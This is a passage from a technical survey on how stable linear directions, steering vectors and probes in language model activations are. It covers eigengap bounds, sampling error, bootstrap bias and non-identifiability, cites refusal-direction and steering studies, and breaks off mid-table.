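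In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) compared subspaces for this reason. They started from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by "is a" relations, such as "a bird is an animal" and "an animal is an organism". Words closer in this tree appear near each other in text more often. Nava and Wyart studied an idealised binary tree in which co-occurrence depends only on distance in the tree and falls as that distance grows. They proved that the leading eigenvectors of the Gram matrix, which contains the dot products between all pairs of word vectors, separate large branches before small ones. For a tree of organisms, the first eigenvector varies only with a word's depth in the tree, the second separates plants from animals, and the third and fourth separate flower from tree and bird from fish.

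Nava and Wyart describe how co-occurrence falls with the distance t between words in a hierarchy, using the fitted curve 1.967e^(−1.235t). For the seven words organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish, this curve gives the eigenvalues 3.47, 2.71, 1.80, 1.80, 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06. The third and fourth are equal because the hierarchy is symmetric. One eigenvector for this shared value separates flower from tree, and another separates bird from fish. Any mixture of the two is also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so noise in real word counts decides which mixture appears as the third eigenvector.

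They therefore computed the overlap between the first k eigenvectors of the theoretical matrix and the first k of the measured one, for every k. This removes most of the problem, but the subspace can still be unstable when the gap after the kth eigenvalue is small. For the seven words, the gap after the second eigenvalue is 0.91, so the theorem's guarantee holds for changes with a norm of up to 0.45. The gap after the fourth is only 0.07. The third and fourth eigenvalues are equal, so a low overlap at k = 3 would be weak evidence that the two matrices differ much.

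For the main test, Nava and Wyart used trees of 15 words and sampled up to 5,000 trees for each root word. They summed the overlap minus its chance level, k/15, over all k. This sum averages 0 for random subspaces and is 7 for a perfect match. They tested word2vec-style vectors built directly from Wikipedia word co-occurrences and the vectors that the language model Gemma 2B uses to score output tokens. Both aligned with the theory clearly better than two controls, one that shuffled words across the vocabulary and one that shuffled them only within each tree. Residual-stream activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B also aligned better than the controls, but their alignment was much weaker.

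The subspaces in this study lie in the 15-dimensional space of words, where rotating a model's activations has no effect. The results are therefore better evidence for a shared pattern of similarities between words than for the stability of any activation vector. The study's perturbation bound also needs a correction before reuse. It divides ‖E‖ by the gap of the unperturbed matrix, but the example with entries 3 and 1 shows that the numerator must be 2‖E‖.

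### What E is for new prompts and for a new model

When the model is fixed and the prompts are a random sample, M is the covariance matrix Σ over all prompts of that kind, and E is the sampling error Σ̂ − Σ. The entry of E that mixes the first two eigenvectors is the average, over n prompts, of the product of the activation's coordinates along them, each measured from its mean. The true average of this product is zero. For Gaussian activations its variance is λ₁λ₂, so the entry has a standard deviation of √(λ₁λ₂/n). For small turns, the typical turn of the first eigenvector towards the second is this amount divided by the gap:

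√(λ₁λ₂/n)/(λ₁ − λ₂)

If the eigenvalues are 10 and 5, about 200 prompts reduce this rotation to 0.1 radians, or 5.7°. If they are 10 and 9, it takes about 9,000 prompts. Estimates from two independent samples of the same size differ from each other by √2 times as much, because both contain errors.

The norm ‖E‖ combines errors in all directions. In *Anchoring the Eigengap*, Dhinagar, Chhatbar and colleagues (2026) take it to be of order √(d/n) for n examples in d dimensions, and regard a component as recoverable only if its eigenvalue exceeds this level. That is not enough to identify a single eigenvector, because two eigenvalues far above the noise can still be equal. Their experiments use images. In one, they gave handwritten digits random coloured backgrounds and trained encoders on 0.5% to 2% of the 60,000 pictures. An encoder trained only on images had a leading subspace far from the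 one learned from the full data, while an encoder trained with accompanying text kept its leading directions. This is weak evidence about resampling with a fixed model, since each encoder was trained separately and its coordinates need not match another's.

For a fine-tuned model, one can run the same prompts through both versions. If training changes each activation h to h + Δ, where Δ may differ from prompt to prompt, then

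E = Cov(h, Δ) + Cov(Δ, h) + Cov(Δ, Δ)

Adding prompts makes the estimate of E more precise but does not shrink E, because E describes a real difference between the models. If the two models receive different prompts, E also contains sampling error, and either that error or the real difference could have rotated the subspace.

A large E does not necessarily rotate the eigenvectors. Suppose fine-tuning enlarges every activation by 10%. This multiplies the covariance matrix by 1.21, so E = 0.21Σ. If the first two eigenvalues were 10 and 8, then ‖E‖ = 2.1, and the bound on the sine is also 2.1. The condition fails, even though no eigenvector has moved. A much smaller E can rotate an eigenvector by a large angle if it mixes two directions with nearly equal variance.

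### Few prompts in many dimensions

The bounds become useless when researchers estimate directions in thousands of dimensions from a few hundred prompts, as they often do. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) notes that its version is uninformative when the dimension d is much larger than the sample size n. The spiked covariance model gives more exact answers under stronger assumptions. It assumes Gaussian data with variance 1 + s along one direction, v, and variance 1 in every direction orthogonal to v. The strength of the spike, s, is also the eigengap.

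Let γ = d/n, and let both d and n grow while their ratio stays fixed. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the limit for the first principal component v̂ of the sample. If s is greater than √γ,

cos²(v̂, v) → (1 − γ/s²)/(1 + γ/s)

If s is √γ or less, the cosine tends to zero. This threshold is known as the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) transition (*Sparse PCA*, 2024). Below it, the sample's first principal component contains essentially no information about v, even though v is the direction of largest variance in the population.

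With 4,096 dimensions and 512 prompts, γ = 8 and the threshold is 2.83. Increasing the number of prompts to 4,096 lowers both γ and the threshold to 1.

| Strength s | Cosine with v, 512 prompts | Cosine between two samples of 512 | Cosine with v, 4,096 prompts | Cosine between two samples of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

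The cosines between two samples are lower because both estimates contain errors. In this model, the errors of independent samples point in unrelated directions perpendicular to v, so the cosine between the estimates is the product of their cosines with v (after fixing the signs). A cosine of 0.70 between two such samples therefore implies that each estimate has a cosine of about 0.84 (the square root of 0.70) with the true direction.

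Davis–Kahan gives no guarantee even for the strongest spike in the table. With γ = 8, noise alone produces sample eigenvalues of up to (1 + √γ)² ≈ 14.7, although the true variance is 1. The norm of E is therefore at least 13.7, and with a gap of 20 the bound on the sine is at least 1.37, which is uninformative because a sine cannot exceed 1. The actual cosine of 0.84 corresponds to a sine of 0.55.

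The same inflation makes the sample's eigenvalues a poor guide to the population's. When the spike is above the threshold, the leading sample eigenvalue tends to (1 + s)(1 + γ/s). A spike of strength 5 has a population eigenvalue of 6 but a sample eigenvalue of 15.6, just above the top of the noise at 14.7. The gap therefore shrinks from 5 in the population to about 0.9 in the sample. A spike of strength 2 is below the threshold, so its sample eigenvalue can't be distinguished from the noise.

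PCA on pair differences with random signs, described earlier, fits this model quite closely. The average difference m adds ‖m‖² to the variance along m. If the differences otherwise have variance τ² in every direction, the spike has strength ‖m‖²/τ². PCA cannot detect a shift below the threshold, although a difference of means computed from the same pairs would still point partly in the direction of the shift.

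In real activations, the background variance differs across directions, so d/n can greatly overstate the problem. If that variance were spread evenly over 200 dimensions (the upper limit Ying and colleagues estimated for their data) and absent elsewhere, 512 prompts would give γ = 0.39. The formula then gives a cosine of 0.87 for the spike of strength 2 that was lost when γ was 8.

### Random changes and aligned changes

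The Davis–Kahan bound holds for every E with a given norm, including one that mixes exactly the two eigenvectors with the smallest gap. Random noise rarely does this. To first order, v₁ turns towards another eigenvector vⱼ by vⱼᵀEv₁/(λ₁ − λⱼ), so each turn depends on a single entry of E in the eigenvector basis. For example, suppose a 4,096-dimensional matrix has eigenvalues of 10 and 9, with all others close to zero, and we add symmetric Gaussian noise with ‖E‖ = 1. The bound is 2, which rules out no angle, but a typical entry of E is only 1/128. The first eigenvector turns towards the second by about 0.008 radians, and its turns towards the other 4,094 combine to about 0.05. The total is 2.9°, which depends mostly on the size of the noise relative to λ₁ and very little on the small gap.

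*Fast exact recovery of noisy matrix from few entries* (2025) describes theorems that make this idea rigorous. For low-rank matrices with random noise, O'Rourke, Vu and Wang largely replaced the ratio of noise to gap with the ratio of noise to signal, which can be far smaller. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, obtained a bound for gaps too small for the classical theorem to be useful. The bound works well when E is uncorrelated with M. *Geometric bias in eigenspace perturbation under random heterogeneous noise* (2026) allows the noise variance to differ between entries, but its main bounds still require the smallest signal eigenvalue to be at least three times ‖E‖.

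Randomness does not always reduce the angle. In *Unperturbed*, Eldridge, Belkin and Wang (2017) tested random graphs with a known community structure. The total change in the leading eigenvector was close to the Davis–Kahan bound, although the largest change in any single coordinate was much smaller than classical theory predicted.

These sharper bounds are more relevant to new prompts than to fine-tuning, because training changes a model in ways that depend on its activations. In a linear layer, for example, the weight gradient is a combination of the layer's input activations. This dependence can make a subspace less stable than random noise would, but it can also help keep the subspace stable.

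Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning in language and vision models. The leading vectors generally changed little, mainly because the weight change was small compared with the original weights, which is consistent with the theorems. In some cases the largest singular value of the change was as large as that of the original matrix, but the leading vectors still stayed in place because the change was aligned with them. It changed the singular values without rotating the vectors. Fine-tuning on random labels changed the singular vectors substantially.

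Performance was consistent with this. In a BERT model fine-tuned on two language tasks, restoring the original singular vectors while keeping the new singular values barely changed performance, whereas substituting random vectors seriously damaged it. So a failed gap condition is not by itself evidence of instability. These results are about weights, though, and may not hold for activations, which also depend on the inputs and all earlier layers.

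### Checking the condition in practice

When M is a population covariance, both δ and ‖E‖ are unknown. The theorem treats the two matrices symmetrically, so one can use the sample's gap in place of the population's. To estimate ‖E‖ roughly, one can split the prompts into two halves and take half the norm of the difference between their covariance matrices. With both halves available, however, one can also measure the angle between their subspaces directly, which is usually more informative than a worst-case bound. The eigenvalues are then most useful for explaining why a component is unstable and for deciding which components to treat as a group. A similar decision arises in grouping SAE features into subspaces, but those features have no eigenvalues to guide it.

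No published study appears to have measured the eigengap for directions in a language model's activations and then tested the guarantee by fine-tuning the model. The closest is a side experiment in *ZO-Act* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a method for fine-tuning without backpropagation. They fully fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for three epochs on judging whether one sentence follows from another. At three depths in the model, they compared the leading singular vectors of the activations entering the attention layer's query projection before and after fine-tuning. The subspace overlap was close to 1 for the first singular vector and only slightly lower for the first 32, compared with a chance level of 0.008 for 32 directions out of 4,096.

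This is encouraging, but Dong and colleagues did not report the singular values, so we cannot tell whether the gap condition held or the subspaces were stable for another reason. Their definition also does not subtract the mean activation, so the first singular vector probably points largely along that mean, which we would expect to be stable. The experiment provides no information about directions with too little variance to be among the first 32 singular vectors, and a direction for refusal or truth may be one of these.

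*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) tracks gaps during training, but for parameter updates. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the widest relative gap came after the third singular value, which was only about 1.12 times the fourth. If gaps between activation directions are similarly narrow, the theorems will often fail to guarantee stability even where a direct comparison shows it.

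## How much a direction changes when the examples are redrawn

The stability of a difference of means depends on how far each class average is from that class's average over unlimited examples, relative to the distance between the classes. It does not depend on an eigengap.

### The error of a difference of means

Let δ be the true difference between the class means, and let v̂ = δ + e be the estimate from n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, all drawn independently. The average of n independent activations has covariance Σ/n, so the covariance of e is Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋. Its trace, the sum of the variances of all coordinates, is the expected squared length of the error:

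E‖e‖² = tr(Σ₊)/n₊ + tr(Σ₋)/n₋

Call the ratio of this quantity to ‖δ‖² r. If the noise is spread over many dimensions, e is nearly perpendicular to δ and its length is close to the expected one. Then v̂·δ ≈ ‖δ‖² and ‖v̂‖² ≈ ‖δ‖²(1 + r), so

cos(v̂, δ) ≈ 1/√(1 + r)

A second estimate v̂′ from new examples has its own error, nearly perpendicular to both δ and e. The dot product of the two estimates is again about ‖δ‖², but now both lengths contain noise:

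cos(v̂, v̂′) ≈ 1/(1 + r)

For example, let ‖δ‖ = 1 and let each class have a total variance of 100.

| Examples per class | r | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine between two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

If two classes are one unit apart and a total variance of 100 is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation along any one direction is only 0.16. A direction estimated from 200 examples per class then separates the class means by about 4.5 standard deviations, which gives an AUC above 0.99. Two such estimates are 60° apart, but both classify almost perfectly.

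The approximations get worse when a few directions contain most of the variance. If the noise is spread evenly over m dimensions, the dot product of the two errors, relative to ‖δ‖², has a standard deviation of r/√m. For r = 1, this is 0.016 with 4,096 dimensions but 0.5 with four, where the cosine can take almost any value. The very large coordinates described earlier can concentrate the variance in this way, which is another reason to rescale coordinates before comparing mean differences.

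Nobody knows δ in practice, but one can estimate r by splitting the examples into two halves with no example in common. If the directions from the two halves have a cosine of c, then r for a half is 1/c − 1, and r for the full set is half of that. Two independent samples of the full size would therefore agree at

2c/(1 + c)

and the full-sample direction has a cosine with the true one equal to the square root of this. (Psychologists know the expression as the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of a test.) Halves that agree at 0.50 imply 0.67 between full samples and 0.82 with the true direction. A single split gives a noisy c, so it is better to average over several.

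Many steering datasets consist of pairs, such as the same question with two different answers. Subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels whatever they share. If Δ is the difference within a pair, the expected squared error for n pairs is tr(Cov(Δ))/n, which can be much smaller than the value given by the formula for independent classes.

### When only the contrast examples are redrawn

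Wenkmann and Garreau analysed the random examples against which researchers train concept activation vectors. Labelled examples of a concept are scarce (a typical concept in Broden, a widely used image collection, has about 50), while random images cost almost nothing. They therefore keep n concept examples fixed and let the number N of random examples grow. Their main theorem concerns the weights β_N of a logistic regression with a penalty on their length, and it needs four assumptions:

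- The random examples surround the mean of the concept examples, so that in every direction from that mean a non-negligible share of them lies beyond it.
- The intercept α_N falls as the concept class becomes rarer, in such a way that N·exp(α_N) approaches a constant.
- The weights β_N converge to some fixed vector β_∞.
- The random activations have light tails, as Gaussian or bounded activations do.

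Under these assumptions, √N(β_N − β_∞) converges to a normal distribution with mean zero. The proof expands the gradient of the loss around β_∞. The random part of that gradient is an average over N independent examples, so the central limit theorem applies to it. Multiplying by an inverse Hessian then converts the gradient's fluctuations into fluctuations of the weights. With one more technical condition, the total variance of β_N falls as 1/N. The third assumption already implies that a stable direction exists in the limit, so the theorem adds the rate of convergence. For a difference of means, the total variance is exactly tr(Σ_z)/N for every N, where Σ_z is the covariance of the random examples.

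That expression is one of the two terms in the error formula. The other term, for the concept examples, is missing because those examples never change. In the worked example above, 50 concept examples contribute an error of 100/50 = 2, so even with unlimited random examples, the direction would have a cosine of only 0.58 with the true one. If two researchers each used a different set of 50 concept examples, the cosine between their directions would be 0.33, even though each researcher's own reruns would agree perfectly. In an appendix, Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of concept examples and found that the variability generally fell as that number grew.

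Their experiments cover image, text, tabular and image–text models, including a small chat model, SmolLM2-1.7B. For each sample size N between 10 and 300, they computed 50 vectors, and they repeated this ten times. The variance fell roughly as 1/N throughout, though for logistic regression it also seems to level off. On one layer of a BERT sentiment classifier, the fitted curve for logistic regression is 4.02/N + 0.121, so at N = 300 the constant, which is absent from the theory, accounts for nine tenths of the variance. For the difference of means on the same layer, the fitted constant is almost zero. Changing the classifier's initialisation seed made almost no difference, which suggests that the examples are the main source of variation.

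The TCAV score, which people usually compute from these vectors, is less stable than the vectors themselves. It is the share of a class's inputs that the vector pushes towards the class, so each input contributes only a sign. If the limiting vector β_∞ has no effect on the output for some input, the sign for that input depends on the small error that remains, however large N is. Suppose that of 100 zebra images, 50 always count as positive, 10 always count as negative, and 40 are unaffected by β_∞ and flip together. The score is then either 0.9 or 0.5, and adding more random examples will not make it settle on one. If β_∞ has a small but nonzero effect for an input, the sign does eventually settle, but possibly only at a very large N.

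Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend using the difference of means with as many random examples as practical to get a stable vector, for example for steering. To get a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. However, the average estimates the expected score at that particular N, so two groups using different values of N may get stable scores that disagree.

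### Redrawing the pairs behind a steering vector

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to how uneven steering can be. The study covered two models, now old, and 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a chat model's personality and attitudes. In several datasets, steering shifted the model away from the intended answer on almost half of the inputs. This left open whether the vectors were badly estimated or no single vector would have worked.

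In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured how much a steering vector changes with the sample of pairs used to compute it, using 36 datasets and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each pair consists of the same question with two different answers, one that matches the behaviour and one that does not. The steering vector is the average difference between their activations at the answer token in layer 13. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 for each size, and calculated the cosine similarity between each subset's vector and the reference. For most datasets, the similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

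The error formula explains why some datasets converged much faster than others. Braun compared the length of the individual differences with the length of their average, which is shorter because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. The ratio is about 2 for the datasets that were easiest to steer and more than 4 for the hardest. Let k be the noise per pair relative to the signal, tr(Cov(Δ))/‖δ‖², so that r = k/n. The squared length of a single difference averages ‖δ‖²(1 + k), and the lengths vary little within a dataset, so a ratio of 2 means k ≈ 3 and a ratio of 4 means k ≈ 15. A dataset with a ratio of 4 therefore needs about five times as many pairs as one with a ratio of 2 to reach the same precision.

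*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* contains a similar measurement for refusal in Gemma-2-9B. From large pools of harmful prompts that the model had refused and harmless ones that it had answered, the researchers drew 100 small sets, each with 32 prompts of either kind. The resulting directions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the full pools, and the lowest was 0.90. This corresponds to r = 0.085 and, with 32 prompts per class, to k ≈ 2.7. A separate split-half comparison gave 0.92, which is 0.96 squared, as one would expect if the halves were of similar size. (A summary table in the paper has 0.92 for the comparison with the full pool too, which would roughly double k.)

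The next table gives the agreement that the formula predicts for these values of k. Neither source measured these figures directly.

| Contrast | k | Two samples of 32 | Two samples of 100 | Examples per class (or pairs) for agreement of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Gemma-2-9B | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.97 | about 50 |
| Braun's easiest datasets | 3 | 0.91 | 0.97 | about 60 |
| Braun's hardest datasets | 15 or more | 0.68 | 0.87 | about 290 |
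| Worked example | 200 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 3,800 |

Researchers commonly use 32 prompts per class. That may be enough for a contrast as stark as harmful versus harmless, but for a subtler behaviour, another sample of that size would not reproduce the same vector.

Vectors that converged faster also steered better in Braun's experiments. Across the 36 datasets, greater agreement among the individual differences correlated with a larger average effect and with fewer inputs moved in the wrong direction. A natural explanation is that a single vector works when the behaviour corresponds to a single direction. But vector length may account for some of the correlation. Braun added the average difference without rescaling it, and this average is shorter when the individual differences cancel, so the hardest datasets were also steered with shorter vectors. A shorter vector alone would not reverse the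 effect on individual inputs, however, and in some datasets steering moved about half of the inputs in the wrong direction.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* recomputed 11 refusal directions for Gemma with up to 128 refusal-type prompts each instead of 32, then repeated the steering experiment. This check compares behaviour rather than angles between directions. Accuracy, refusal and over-refusal changed by at most 0.04, and the paper concludes that the directions are robust. The evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because five of the 11 directions already made the model refuse every test prompt, including harmless ones, at the strength used. None of the three figures changed for those five, but a noticeably different vector could have had the same effect. Also, seven of the 11 categories had fewer than 128 prompts available, and one had only 47.

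### Why probe weights vary more than their accuracy

Logistic probes are harder to reproduce than mean differences, and the reason is visible in the equation that the fitted weights satisfy. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², the best weights obey

λw = Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)hᵢ

where hᵢ is the activation of example i, yᵢ is its label (1 or 0) and pᵢ is the probability that the probe assigns to label 1. The weight vector is thus a sum of training activations, each multiplied by the probe's error on that example.

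If the penalty is strong, w stays short and every pᵢ is close to ½ (with equally large classes). All examples then count equally, and w is parallel to the difference of means. If the penalty is weak, the probe fits most examples closely, and the sum depends mainly on the few near the boundary, which are replaced when the examples are redrawn. With more dimensions than examples, a hyperplane can nearly always separate the classes perfectly, whatever the labels, so a weak penalty almost always has this effect. Without a penalty, there is then no best w, because making a separating w longer always improves the fit, and the result depends on when the software stops.

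*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) gives a typical case, with 32 pairs of training examples for each moral concept and activations of 2,048 dimensions. Each probe fits 2,049 parameters to 64 examples. According to the paper, the probe's accuracy may be robust while its direction is noisy. Its weights must also lie in the space spanned by the 64 training activations, so a probe trained on 64 other examples would be confined to a different space.

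More examples do not remove the problem entirely. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated and coordinate j has standard deviation σⱼ. Its ideal weight is δⱼ/σⱼ². The sampling error of δⱼ is of order σⱼ/√n, so the error of the weight is of order 1/(σⱼ√n), which is largest where the activations vary least. This error changes the scores by an amount of order 1/√n, the same for every coordinate. Low-variance coordinates can therefore dominate a plain cosine between two probes.

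*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The probes separate two outcomes, which the paper calls recovering and failed. The median cosine between a probe's weights w and its "activation pattern", Cov(h)w, was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99, which is partly expected because the two vectors are parallel by algebra for the best linear classifier. The weights also varied more with the choice of training questions, so the researchers built their directions from means.

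*Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) uses the covariance-weighted cosine to compare five refits of a detector for AI-generated images. The overall decision boundary was reproducible, but when the detector was built from eight separate axes, the individual axes were not reproducible, even after the researchers matched them between refits and ignored their signs.

Stronger regularisation makes probe weights more repeatable. Wenkmann and Garreau found lower variability with a stronger penalty in a small tabular model. They measured variability by total variance, which also falls when the vectors get shorter, so the directions may have stabilised less than the fall in variance implies. A strong penalty also pulls the probe towards the difference of means, which loses some of the noise cancellation that is the reason to train a probe. Two probes with different penalties can each be stable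 and still point in very different directions, so anyone comparing probes across samples needs to keep the penalty fixed.

### Overlapping samples and linked examples

Most stability checks reuse examples, which raises the cosine between directions even when the labels carry no signal. For 500 pairs with meaningless labels (δ = 0), the mean differences over all pairs and over a random subset of 150 have an expected cosine of about √(150/500) = 0.55, because the full set includes the subset. Two random subsets of 150 share 45 pairs on average, so their expected cosine is about 0.30, compared with zero for independent samples.

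Braun's subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference vector. For a dataset with a length ratio of 4, the formula gives a cosine of 0.97 between the direction from 150 pairs and a reference that includes those pairs. The cosine would be 0.94 with a reference computed from 500 new pairs, and 0.91 between directions from two independent samples of 150. The conclusion that about 150 pairs are enough for most datasets therefore holds only if a cosine of about 0.9 is good enough.

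*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports cosines above 0.99 between vectors computed from 200 to 500 examples. Independent samples probably would not agree this closely on every dataset. With k = 15, vectors from two separate samples of 200 should have a cosine of 0.93. Each dataset has 1,000 examples, and if 500 are set aside for evaluation, any two draws of 500 from the rest contain the same examples. The refusal study has the same problem on a smaller scale. It reports cosines of 0.96 to 0.99 within each category of refusal, but its hate-speech category has only 50 prompts, so two sets of 32 share at least 14 of them. Its figure of 0.96 from large pools is more trustworthy.

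The bootstrap always has this bias because it draws n examples with replacement from the original n, so each resample contains about 63% of the original examples. For a difference of means, the expected cosine between a bootstrap direction and the full-data direction is √((1 + r)/(1 + 2r)), which never falls below 0.71, even for pure noise. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* uses 200 such resamples and counts a direction as stable if the average cosine exceeds 0.8. If that cosine is 0.8 for a difference of means, r ≈ 1.3, and directions from two independent samples would have a cosine of only 0.44. The numbers for the paper's probes will differ, but a threshold of 0.8 is clearly lenient. Comparing directions from disjoint halves of the data avoids this bias because the halves share no examples.

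Disjoint halves are still misleading when the examples are linked. Suppose the 200 prompts in each class come from 10 templates with 20 fillings each, the two classes use different templates, and differences between templates account for half of the variance of 100. The templates contribute an error of 50/10 = 5 per class and the fillings only 50/200 = 0.25, so r is 10.5 instead of 1.

| How the prompts are split | Expected cosine between the halves |
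|---|---|
| Every template's fillings divided between the halves | 0.92 |
| Each template entirely in one half | 0.05 |

In the first split, both halves contain the same template errors, and the agreement these errors produce cannot be distinguished from a stable direction. Only the second split shows how much the direction would change with new templates.

Examples that depend on each other should be resampled as whole groups, which statisticians call a cluster bootstrap. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, used one to study vectors for mathematical concepts such as "group" and "ring". Many of his statistics are averages over pairs of concepts, and two pairs that share a concept depend on the same texts. He therefore resampled concepts and recomputed each statistic on all pairs among those drawn. Resampling the pairs one by one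 would have made the resamples too similar and the confidence intervals too narrow. Paraphrases of one request, turns of one conversation and prompts that a language model wrote from one instruction should be kept together for the same reason. A question should also stay with its two answers, but separating them destroys the cancellation within pairs and so makes the vector look less stable than it is, rather than more.

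Scoring a text against a concept vector it helped to build also distorts the score. The dot product of the text's activation with the vector includes that activation's squared length divided by the number of texts. Gangloff notes that when activations have many dimensions, this term is large enough to raise the score even for random activations. He rebuilt the vector without each text before scoring that text.

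### What a perfectly repeatable direction can still get wrong

As the number of examples grows, v̂ approaches the true difference between the two sets of prompts, which may not match the intended concept. For example, if the harmful prompts are mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly commands, v̂ approaches the sum of a harmfulness part and a question part. If these parts are perpendicular and the question part is twice as long, the limit has a cosine of 0.45 with the harmfulness direction. Directions computed from different large samples would still agree almost perfectly, and adding more prompts of the same kind would not correct the error.

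*Molecules Meet Language* (2026) uses probes to read chemical properties from a model's internal representation of molecules. For nearly every property, the directions from 100 bootstrap resamples had a median cosine close to 1 with the original direction. The paper warns that this shows the direction is robust, but not that it is free of confounding influences.

Prompt format can change a steering vector more than redrawing the examples does. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions in seven formats, which differed in whether the prompt contained the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or five worked examples. The cosines between vectors from different formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of the formats whose vectors agreed least with the others were the most repeatable when the examples were redrawn. Braun found that with an instruction and no answer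 in the prompt, ten pairs were usually enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the reference vector, probably because the instruction adds a similar difference to every pair. No format steered clearly better than the others, so repeatability within a format was a poor guide to which vector to use.

Balancing the prompts helps, but it does not always remove the influence of answer labels. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the answer showing the behaviour was labelled A or B, or Yes or No where that applied, to keep the vector from simply encoding a letter. The effect of steering still depended on the label, and in some datasets the answer's position and wording accounted for much of the variation between inputs. Resampling could not have revealed this, because every redrawn sample was balanced in the same way.

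A better test compares the direction with simpler features of the same prompts. Gangloff built a second set of concept vectors using only the frequencies of words and word pairs in the same texts. His activation vectors reflected how closely two mathematical concepts are related, but the word-frequency vectors did so equally well or better. After he removed what word frequencies could explain, the activation vectors no longer reflected these relationships.

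The refusal study also took prompts from a second source, XSTest, a benchmark of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that look unsafe. Directions from the original pools had an average cosine of 0.70 with the XSTest direction. Sampling error explains little of this disagreement. Directions from the small sets have a cosine of 0.96 with the direction from their own pool, and the XSTest direction was computed from 161 refused and 194 answered prompts. So if both sources were equally noisy and represented the same contrast, the cosine should have been about 0.95. After correction for that noise, the two sources' directions are still a little over 40° apart.

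## Different extraction methods and directions with the same effect

Two refusal directions that are 40° apart may still make a model refuse equally often, because many different changes to an activation can produce the same change in behaviour. An equal effect is therefore not enough to show that both are estimates of one underlying direction and that the angle between them is error.

### Why behaviour does not determine the vector

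Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument with the Jacobian J. This matrix contains the derivatives of the model's output scores, one for each possible next token, with respect to the activation at the steered layer. If the later layers respond linearly, adding αv to the activation h gives

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

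The null space of J contains every vector n for which Jn = 0. For any such n,

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so adding v + n changes the output exactly as adding v does. Since n can have any length, a null space that contains anything besides zero gives infinitely many vectors with different directions and the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore call v non-identifiable: no amount of data on the model's outputs can single it out.

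In the toy model from the first section, for example, the refusal score is the first coordinate minus the second, so the null space is the line spanned by (1, 1). The vectors p = (1, 0) and t = (0, −1) are at right angles, but they steered identically because their difference, (1, 1), lies in the null space. Vectors with the same effect can be even further apart in angle. If two vectors share a component of length 1 perpendicular to the null space and have opposite null-space components of length L, their cosine is (1 − L²)/(1 + L²), which is −0.6 for L = 2.

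A real model may not meet the proof's conditions exactly. J differs between prompts, so n must be in the null space of J for every prompt. J may also have no null space, because a language model has more tokens in its vocabulary than coordinates in its activations. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on the "effective" rank of J, which ignores small singular values. Adding n then changes the output slightly, or a lot if n is long enough.

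They also estimate this rank from activations rather than from J. On 200 prompts, they counted the singular values of the activation covariance above 0.01, and found 57 to 63 in Llama-3.1-8B (4,096 dimensions) and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B (2,048). But a covariance matrix computed from 200 activations has at most 199 nonzero singular values, so at least 95% of the singular values for Llama and 90% for Qwen had to be zero, whatever the activations were. Covariance also measures the directions in which activations vary, and as in the toy model, these need not be the directions the later layers respond to. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not shown that the two spaces coincide.

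Two vectors can have the same effect on a single behaviour under a much weaker condition. Let g be the gradient of a score for that behaviour, such as the log odds of refusal. Adding a small vector v changes the score by g·v, so v and u have the same effect whenever g·v = g·u. This is only one constraint on a vector of 4,096 numbers. For example, 25 mutually perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.2 with g, and each will match a push along g if it is five times as long. They may still affect the rest of the model's output in quite different ways.

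### Testing the evidence for equivalence

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on the instruction-tuned versions of both models with five traits. For each trait, they computed a difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts and added it at the middle layer. Other language models scored the resulting text for the trait from 0 to 1. They compared vectors using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two mean scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They treated two vectors as equivalent if the absolute value of d was below 0.2.

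In one experiment, they added a random vector perpendicular to v. With ten random vectors per trait, the average absolute d was between 0.06 and 0.19. In another, they replaced v with the first principal component of the activations from the same prompts:

| Trait | Llama: cosine | Llama: d | Qwen: cosine | Qwen: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
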